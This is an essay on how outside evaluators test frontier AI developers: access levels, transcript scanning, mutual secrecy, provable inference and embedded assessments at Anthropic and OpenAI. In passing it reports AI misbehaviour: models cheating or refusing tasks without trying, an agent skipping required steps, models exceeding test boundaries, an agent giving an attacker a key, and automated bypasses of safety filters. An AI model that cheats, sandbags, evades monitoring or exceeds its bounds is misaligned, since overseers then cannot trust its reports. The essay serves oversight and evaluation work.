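CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employed thousands and had raised tens of billions of dollars. Between September 22 and November 5, METR published four assessments of models or practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, took two people three weeks, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. At that rate, a few dozen people can examine a handful of questions at each company in a year, and more funding alone wouldn't give them more time than the developer allows for each.

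Anthropic said in a post quoted by CNBC that long-term funding for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources". For now, it is paying one evaluator directly, which creates an obvious conflict of interest.

Pooling evaluation records could also save money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish little beyond a score. If whoever ran a benchmark first published the full records, others could spend their budgets on new evaluations.

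Some repetition is worth paying for, though. If three evaluators ran tests that erred independently, and the decision followed the majority, the expected loss in the example would fall from 3.8 to about 1.5. But if all three ran the same flawed test, they would all miss the same model. A pooled fund would therefore do better to support several evaluators who use different methods than to pay three to run the same test.

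### Whether readers can use what they receive

Money spent on tests and records is wasted if nobody can use them, and two law professors think this is usually what happens with disclosure. Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reviewed evidence on laws that require companies and professionals to inform people, and concluded that these laws neither inform people nor improve their decisions. They partly blamed the politics behind the laws and the incentives of those who must disclose, but mainly blamed readers' inability to use what they are given. In a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". His examples include the fine print people deride and the endless terms they click through.

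Frontier AI looks like a hard case for disclosure on this view. The documents are technical, and a new one comes out with each model, so even a reader who can understand them can't keep up with them all. Simplifying the information may not be enough. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, buyers who could see exactly which AI systems were good delegated only slightly more than half of their decisions.

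*Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which compulsory disclosure seems to work. Disclosure plausibly works, for example, when experts read it on other people's behalf. Few savers study a company's accounts, but analysts do, and savers can act on the analysts' conclusions. If an expert needs 200 hours to check a developer's risk report, that time doesn't increase with the number of people who rely on the result.

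The overload critique is therefore much stronger against publishing documents for the general public than against giving them to evaluators, though it still partly applies to evaluators. Someone has to pay expert readers, which brings back the problem of everyone waiting for somebody else to do it, and even fifty experts can receive more records than they can read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that policymakers should work out which problems need regulation and what would help before turning to disclosure. For evaluators, this advice would mean starting from a decision, asking the developer for direct answers to the few questions that could change it, and getting the records needed to check those answers.

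### Reading records with AI

AI tools can do much of the first reading. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Mohl and colleagues describe a similar audit, in which AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks without attempting them. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken those refusals for inability.

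Mohl and colleagues measured how reliable such readers are by comparing the verdicts of AI scanners they built with those of human reviewers. The scanners looked for four kinds of flaw in a test: the answer was visible to the agent, a tool was broken, the agent could guess its way through, or the instructions were unclear about the answer's format. They caught 17% to 93% of the transcripts that the reviewers judged flawed and cleared 84% to 97% of the others, depending on the flaw and on which of two AI models did the scanning.

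Suppose 50 transcripts in a set of 1,000 contain evidence of a broken tool. The better of the two scanners for this flaw caught 74% of flawed transcripts and cleared 89% of sound ones. At those rates, it would flag 37 of the 50 flawed transcripts and about 105 of the 950 sound ones. A person would have to read about 142 transcripts instead of 1,000, but 13 flawed transcripts would go unread, and about three-quarters of the flagged ones would be false alarms.

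Many of the false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. One benchmark deliberately leaves out software that the agent is supposed to install, and the scanners reported this as a fault. The scanners also flagged nearly every transcript from a benchmark where agents are meant to break into systems, because the agents were looking for information they hadn't been given. A person who knew how the tests worked could dismiss these false alarms quickly, which is one reason the researchers recommend that people check whatever a scanner flags.

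The scanners also found real problems that the human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting chart, but it read the labels from the code without running the programs. The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since the reviewers could see the scanners' output and may have missed flaws themselves. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize the scanners' performance, so more careful tuning or newer models would probably do better.

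When an AI judge checks transcripts for defects, misses are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody rechecks the transcripts it clears. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that review the work of agents that handle transactions, argues that evaluators should measure how often a judge misses defects and correct their results for it. If a judge has no false alarms, catches one defect in five, and reports defects in 2% of transcripts, the true rate is about 10%.

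People can check for common flaws by reading only a sample of the transcripts. If 5% of transcripts have a flaw and a human reader spots it 80% of the time, each transcript read has a 4% chance of revealing it. The chance of reading 75 transcripts and finding nothing is then 0.96^75, or just under 5%, so a clean sample of 75 is fairly good evidence that the flaw affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. But the same reader would need a clean sample of about 37,000 to be equally confident that an agent tries something dangerous in fewer than one transcript in 10,000. No evaluator has the staff for that, so an AI would have to do the first reading, and people would see only what it flagged.

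## Choosing the level of access an evaluation needs

Even a well-funded evaluator is limited by its access level, which is how much of a model and its surroundings the developer lets it use or inspect. Deeper access takes more of the developer's time and puts more of its secrets at risk, so an evaluator needs to know which claims require deeper access.

The claim that a model gives no serious help with a biological attack could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep people from using it. For some models, the developer can only make the second claim. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, describes the company's most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical or biological weapons, and lists the safeguards on those models.

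Both versions are easier to refute than to establish. One conversation in which the model helps a novice overcome a real obstacle refutes the first version, while thousands of harmless conversations are only weak evidence for it.

### Testing the model by asking it questions

Anyone with an account can ask the finished product for help. If it gives serious help, both versions of the claim are false. If it refuses, the evaluator learns that a plain request fails, but not whether the model could have answered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of queries may prevent statistically meaningful results. The product is also already on sale, so a bad result comes too late to affect its release.

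Refusals are also weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, on the filters that block requests about biological weapons. It then ran an automated attack system on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. Anthropic reports that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Someone with better tools may therefore get past a filter that an evaluator's staff failed to get past in a week.

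Before release, a developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, and switch off the filters around it. The evaluator can then tell inability from refusal. Biologists can give the model the planning and troubleshooting problems that usually stop novices, and grade its answers. If it does badly, both versions of the claim gain support. If it does well, the first version becomes doubtful and the second depends entirely on the safeguards. The evaluator can measure the safeguards' effect by asking the same questions with and without them. The model's written reasoning may also reveal whether a poor answer reflects a real limit.

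Testing with lowered safeguards has its own dangers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some tests of its models' hacking skills lower safeguards to measure underlying ability. Two of its outside testing partners found incidents in which a model went beyond the test's intended boundaries.

With or without filters, these tests are "black-box", meaning that the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Outside evaluators often had only this level of access in 2024, when Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it was not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends heavily on how well the evaluator chooses them. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior.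 An evaluator who can see inside the model can search for such inputs more efficiently.

### Fine-tuning and looking inside

Charnock and colleagues call the next level "grey-box" access. It lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals and train the model further.

The evaluator can now see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model gives a certain short answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities needs only a single pass to calculate how likely that answer is. This works less well for long answers, such as a laboratory plan, because there are too many ways to word a good one.

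Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. For the biological claim, an evaluator might train the helpful-only model on harmless laboratory troubleshooting and then repeat the original test. If the model still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability, though a week of fine-tuning can't rule out what a well-funded group could achieve in a year. If the model improves, the training may have either uncovered a skill or taught one. To help tell which, the evaluator could give the same training to an older model known to be weak at biology. Fine-tuning matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights (the numbers set during training), because an attacker could then fine-tune it too.

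With full, or "white-box", access, the evaluator can also read and change the model's activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and use its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The evaluator can use gradients to search for prompts that get past the model's refusals, or examine activations for biological knowledge the model never states and for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results, but their evidence comes from models with public weights, and they found no case of outside evaluators trying it on a closed model.

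White-box access mainly strengthens the claim that a model's poor performance reflects a real lack of ability. It is less useful for showing that a model is dangerous, because knowledge found in the activations may never turn into advice anyone could use. If the evaluator finds no such knowledge, the search method may have missed it.

### Documents and staff

Some of the evidence is in the developer's records rather than in the model. If the developer shares an estimate of how much dangerous biology remained in the training data after filtering, the evaluator knows where to test hardest. The developer may also have run its own trial and got a worse result than the evaluator did. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI told it that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful, but an evaluator with the full records could check whether the internal tests were sound.

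Evaluators especially need information from a developer's staff when they check a claim about safeguards. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and an evaluator can't learn by querying the model how many people have exemptions or how carefully the company vets them. Staff can explain this, as well as what happens after a filter is triggered and which employees can use the unfiltered model.

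Documents can't replace testing because they cover only the dangers the developer thought to test for. Charnock and colleagues also note that some faults, such as backdoors, would be very hard to find with queries alone, even if the evaluator had the entire training dataset.

Even with every kind of access, an evaluator may not know whether a novice could do the physical work with the model's help. Finding out requires a trial with people in a laboratory.

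### How much access, and for how long

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it more concrete.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to helpful-only versions with filters off | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
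| Information | Topics excluded from training data, list of safeguards, statements about internal results | Adds the methods behind internal results and the settings used in deployment | Adds the contents of datasets, full internal reports and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

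The code recognizes "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Based on public information, Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding, in order, to their three levels of access. They expect the levels to change, and they think leading developers could already offer the second level.

The time limits are further from current practice than the table suggests. Some evaluators get no access before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier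 developer that had given more. METR later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but it was studying the company's pace of development rather than testing one model before release.

A longer window can delay a release and requires more oversight from the developer's staff. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

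Developers can partly make up for a short evaluation period by offering deeper access to the model. With token probabilities, for example, an evaluator needs fewer repeated runs to get a precise result. Extra documents help less, because evaluators don't have time to read them. A developer that wants to protect its documents could instead offer more access to the model.

The value of deeper access depends on how likely the evaluator already thinks it is that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, that chance was 10%. If fine-tuning raised the share of dangerous models the test catches from 60% to 80%, it would save 2 units, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that.

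But if the helpful-only model failed even the simplest biology tasks, the evaluator might put the chance of danger at 1%. With a loss of 100 units for passing a dangerous model, passing this one untested has an expected loss of 1 unit. The test would flag 10% of safe models, at a loss of 20 units each, so false alarms alone would bring an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.1 × 20, or about 2 units. The evaluator would do better to pass this model without the test and press for deeper access to one that came close to the danger threshold.

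### Secrets on both sides

An evaluator can't judge what access is worth without some idea of what it would find. Arrow described this problem in 1962 in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers of information can't know its value until they have seen it, but by then they already have it and no longer need to pay.

An evaluator that asks for the transcripts of a developer's internal biology tests can't say how much they would change its conclusion until it has read them. If the developer calls them irrelevant, the evaluator can't show otherwise. But if the developer shares them and they turn out to be irrelevant, the developer has revealed its methods without improving the evaluation.

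The paradox is less severe for evaluators than for buyers, because an evaluator wants only to reach a judgement, not to profit from the secret. The developer therefore loses little unless the evaluator passes the information on. Evaluators could do this unintentionally, since they work with several developers and may carry know-how from one to another. Contracts and supervised reading rooms reduce this risk. A developer could also start by sharing a list of its files and letting the evaluator choose a few at random, which would give the evaluator some basis for asking for the rest.

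Evaluators have secrets to protect too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the conflict using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅).

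On the developer's side, P_M includes the model's weights, its design and the details of its safeguards. Even partial access can leak some of this information. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design.

P_E includes the evaluator's test questions, which a model could memorize if they entered its training data. Questions about biological weapons could also be dangerous themselves. When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not the fully held-out one. The developer may also want to see the questions its model failed, to fix the fault or dispute the result.

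Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements rarely protect the evaluator. They argue that this makes evaluations harder to trust, because a developer that knows the test can build a model to pass it.

### What hardware and cryptography can prove

The developer and the auditor could both keep their secrets if the test ran on a machine that neither could look inside. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verification, describes work by the nonprofit OpenMined on audits in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditor doesn't share its test.

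Confidential computing could let an evaluator test a model without the evaluator seeing the model's weights or the developer seeing the questions. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area and produce a signed record, called an attestation, of the software they loaded. The developer would supply the model, the evaluator would supply the questions, and a scoring program that both had inspected would release only the result. The attestation would give both parties reason to believe that the reported score came from running the expected model on the test.

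The developer and the evaluator both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it handles the encryption keys. The protection is limited against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, and the largest models need more memory than current systems can practically handle.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the chip. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. As Anthropic explains in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, then attaches to each response a proof that it came from that model. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the response can check the proof without seeing the weights.

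A developer might have an incentive to submit a cautious version of its model for testing and sell a more capable one. If the evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the weights it tested, customers can check that they are getting the same weights. The fingerprint changes whenever the developer updates the model, so everyone can see that the evaluation covers an older version.

FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one high-end graphics processor could produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took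 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. At about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about 9 seconds.

Producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally. A provider could reduce the extra processing by proving only a random sample of responses. Proving one response in 100 would add about 70% to the usual processor time. If a provider had secretly used a different model for 5% of its responses, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling works only if the provider has to respond before it learns which responses it must prove.

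FlashProve's current limits rule out most serious evaluations. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while an agent can use millions on a single task. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. The version of the model it covers uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling, so its responses could differ from those of the model as providers usually run it.

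Anthropic is also working on checks for its own systems, and in its October 2026 roadmap update it reported a prototype that tests whether production outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because a formal proof is only one of several ways to get the same assurance. Another is recomputation, which means running the same input again and comparing the outputs, though the same model can give slightly different outputs on different runs.

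None of these methods can show that the evaluator chose the right test. A valid certificate might show that a model with a given fingerprint scored 20% on a secret biology test. But the test might cover textbook facts when novices struggle with laboratory technique. The model might have refused most of the questions, or needed tools that the evaluator didn't provide. The developer might also have a more capable model that it never submitted. In each case the certificate would be accurate, but it would not support the claim that the model gives no serious help with an attack.

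Keeping the test secret makes this worse, because readers can't judge questions they can't see. An independent panel of biologists could review the questions in confidence, or the evaluator could publish old questions after replacing them. Readers would still have to trust the panel or assume that the new questions resemble the old ones, but they would have some evidence of the test's quality.

### The risk of holding developers' secrets

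Most evaluations still rely on the evaluator to protect what the developer shares. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents that show how hard this can be.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server and got the key to a developer's models by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens and the developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit.

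The key worked only with public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. If it had worked with a helpful-only model, the attacker could have used that model without safeguards for three weeks.

In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was not supposed to contain sensitive material, but it included some outputs from sensitive models, a category that covers unreleased models and hidden reasoning. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers also probed that part of the system, but METR saw no sign that they found the flaw or took any private data.

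METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates, and puts the two most sensitive behind internal barriers. METR knows of no theft from either. That is some evidence that the barriers work, but sensitive outputs still ended up in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts to its keys where it could.

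Each evaluator that holds a copy of a developer's secret gives attackers another place to steal it from. Developers are targets too, but a small nonprofit can't spend as much on security as a frontier developer can. A serious leak from one evaluator could also give developers a reason to refuse access to the others.

Evaluators can reduce the security risk by limiting what they hold and for how long. Access keys that expire after a few days are less useful to a thief, and an evaluator who reads sensitive files on the developer's machines has no copy to lose. This is one advantage of embedded assessments, though the evaluator then depends on the developer for equipment as well as evidence.

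## Putting evaluators inside the company and keeping them independent

In an embedded assessment, evaluators typically spend weeks or months in the developer's offices, where they can read files on the developer's machines, test its systems and question its staff. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out how such assessments could work.

Some other industries already have outside inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, whereas evaluators at AI companies need the developer's permission. The developer chooses them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back. They see more of the company than other outsiders do, but they also have more to lose by offending it.

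### What evaluators gain by working inside

Evaluators can get documents and interviews without working inside the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave METR some unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. But in a review like this, evaluators mostly learn about things they knew to ask for.

A developer's document might say that a monitoring system checks everything its AI agents do. An evaluator on site can run a harmless test to see whether the system detects it, look through the log of past incidents, and ask the engineers who maintain the system where they think it is weak. Charnock and colleagues expect most embedded assessments to combine systems, staff and documents in this way, because evaluators can use each to find errors in the others.

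Evaluators on site can also start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

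Developers have reason to hesitate, because evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work and a court may later demand what they wrote down. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

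### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. They use "alignment" to mean roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends, without deception or cheating.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what agents can do, alignment, or wider topics such as security | At least agent monitoring, agent limits and alignment |
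| Sources | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the access of a comparable employee and a stated reason for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Until continuous assessment is feasible, scheduled reviews plus extra ones after incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
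| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions |
| Escalation | No set procedure, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The safety employee, then the board, and eventually government in the gravest cases |

The argument for continuous assessment is that developers change their models, tools and monitoring quickly. If evaluators spend two weeks at a company each quarter, they are away for 11 weeks between visits. A fault that appears at a random point in those 11 weeks goes unexamined for an average of five and a half weeks. Continuous assessment removes this gap, but it uses more of the evaluators' scarce staff, and people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticize one another. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't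 work at the developer periodically review the findings.

A developer that decides when reviews happen can invite evaluators when it expects good results. Unannounced visits, which inspectors of food and drug factories use, would prevent that. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, which may need time to vet visitors and set up secure access. They also add little when the evidence would be hard to alter before a scheduled visit.

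One option is an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learns that a review took place. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part. By the logic of unraveling, readers should treat unpublished findings as bad news, but the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment were often too trusting when information was withheld. Some readers might even take the news that a review took place as a sign of safety.

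The right to take a serious problem to the board helps evaluators when managers won't fix it, provided the board is independent enough to act. The right to go to a government would be stronger, but developers might then refuse to host evaluators at all. Charnock and colleagues accept that this right will be difficult to establish while participation is voluntary.

### The first two assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. According to METR, one staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors and secures the company's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of METR finding it.

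Queries from outside the company would probably have missed at least some of these flaws. But this was a single review by one person, and it covered only part of one set of safeguards. The two organizations had only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's public account describes no formal procedure for when Anthropic declines to fix a problem.

METR's work at OpenAI in July and August was a retrospective investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research took part, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The work was planned for two days on site but took six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers flagged gaps in their data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn their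 conclusions from the incomplete set. Even after six days, they had not been able to query the model involved.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that while drafting and editing they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

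That is a reasonable concern, since a harsh report that ends all future access could leave the public worse off. But it can also lead an evaluator to soften a report without the developer asking. Because METR and Redwood were candid, readers can allow for this, though they can't tell how much difference it made.

### Negotiating the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

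Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

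The companies' main worry was that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Evaluation organizations could tolerate that ban if it applied only to individuals, but extending it to whole organizations would be much more damaging, because few are qualified and METR already works with both companies.

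A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a developer finds a training method that makes its models much more capable but harder to monitor, both its rivals and anyone judging the risk would want to know the method. A rule that allows redaction of trade secrets but not of unfavorable findings doesn't settle what to do with information that is both.

On October 15, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

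These terms apply to the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar rights to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

The company being evaluated thus decides whether a new evaluator has earned the right to publish. Anthropic can fairly say it needs to see whether an evaluator it doesn't know keeps secrets. But readers would find it hard to tell whether an evaluator won promotion by protecting secrets or by writing agreeable reports. An outside body could reduce that doubt by setting the conditions for promotion in advance.

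Much also depends on how Anthropic uses its right to redact. METR's November study of the company's pace of development lost most of the evidence METR had found most useful, though that study began before Anthropic announced these terms.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

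Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.

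OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust" and said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. It also said it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The AI newsletter thezvi reproduces the statement in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

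Outsiders can't check either account, because the evidence is in OpenAI's records. The three might have broken a legitimate rule, OpenAI might have used a rule as an excuse, or the two sides might honestly disagree about what Korbak's job allowed him to say.

Whichever is true, the dismissals could make other employees less forthcoming. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell evaluators, and who could be fired for a mistake, are safest saying very little. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have whistleblower protection against retaliation by the developer. Given the dismissals, employees who talk to evaluators seem to need protection too, along with written rules about what they may share.

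The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators. In November it signed a new agreement with METR, but it was narrower than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

That agreement was one of four in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. The others are with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

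Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They will ask whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's own use of its models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

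Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw written reasoning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that this is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

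METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring will happen only if the two agree on its scope.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its work resembles consulting more than auditing. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even after that refusal, an assessor that might later sell itself to the developer has an unusual conflict of interest.

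OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's assessors may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees on the approved list at least know they are allowed to talk, but an employee who isn't on it can't raise a concern with Apollo privately.

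Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Full access would expose much unrelated and personal material, so some limit is understandable, but OpenAI could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss safety incidents.

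The public also cannot learn everything the assessors find. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones outsiders know least about. OpenAI can redact some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavorable. To partly offset these limits, Transluce will say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

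Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation on these terms isn't truly independent. That is true of the arrangement as a whole, because OpenAI makes the final decisions on scope, staff and evidence. But the assessors' right to describe these limits is valuable, because a reader who learns that OpenAI refused a request for certain training records knows which of the report's conclusions to trust less.

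### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide which organizations assess them, and OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team. Some vetting is normal. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a country's consent for each nuclear inspector it assigns there, partly to protect industrial secrets. But unlike the AI companies, a country can't replace the agency with a friendlier one.

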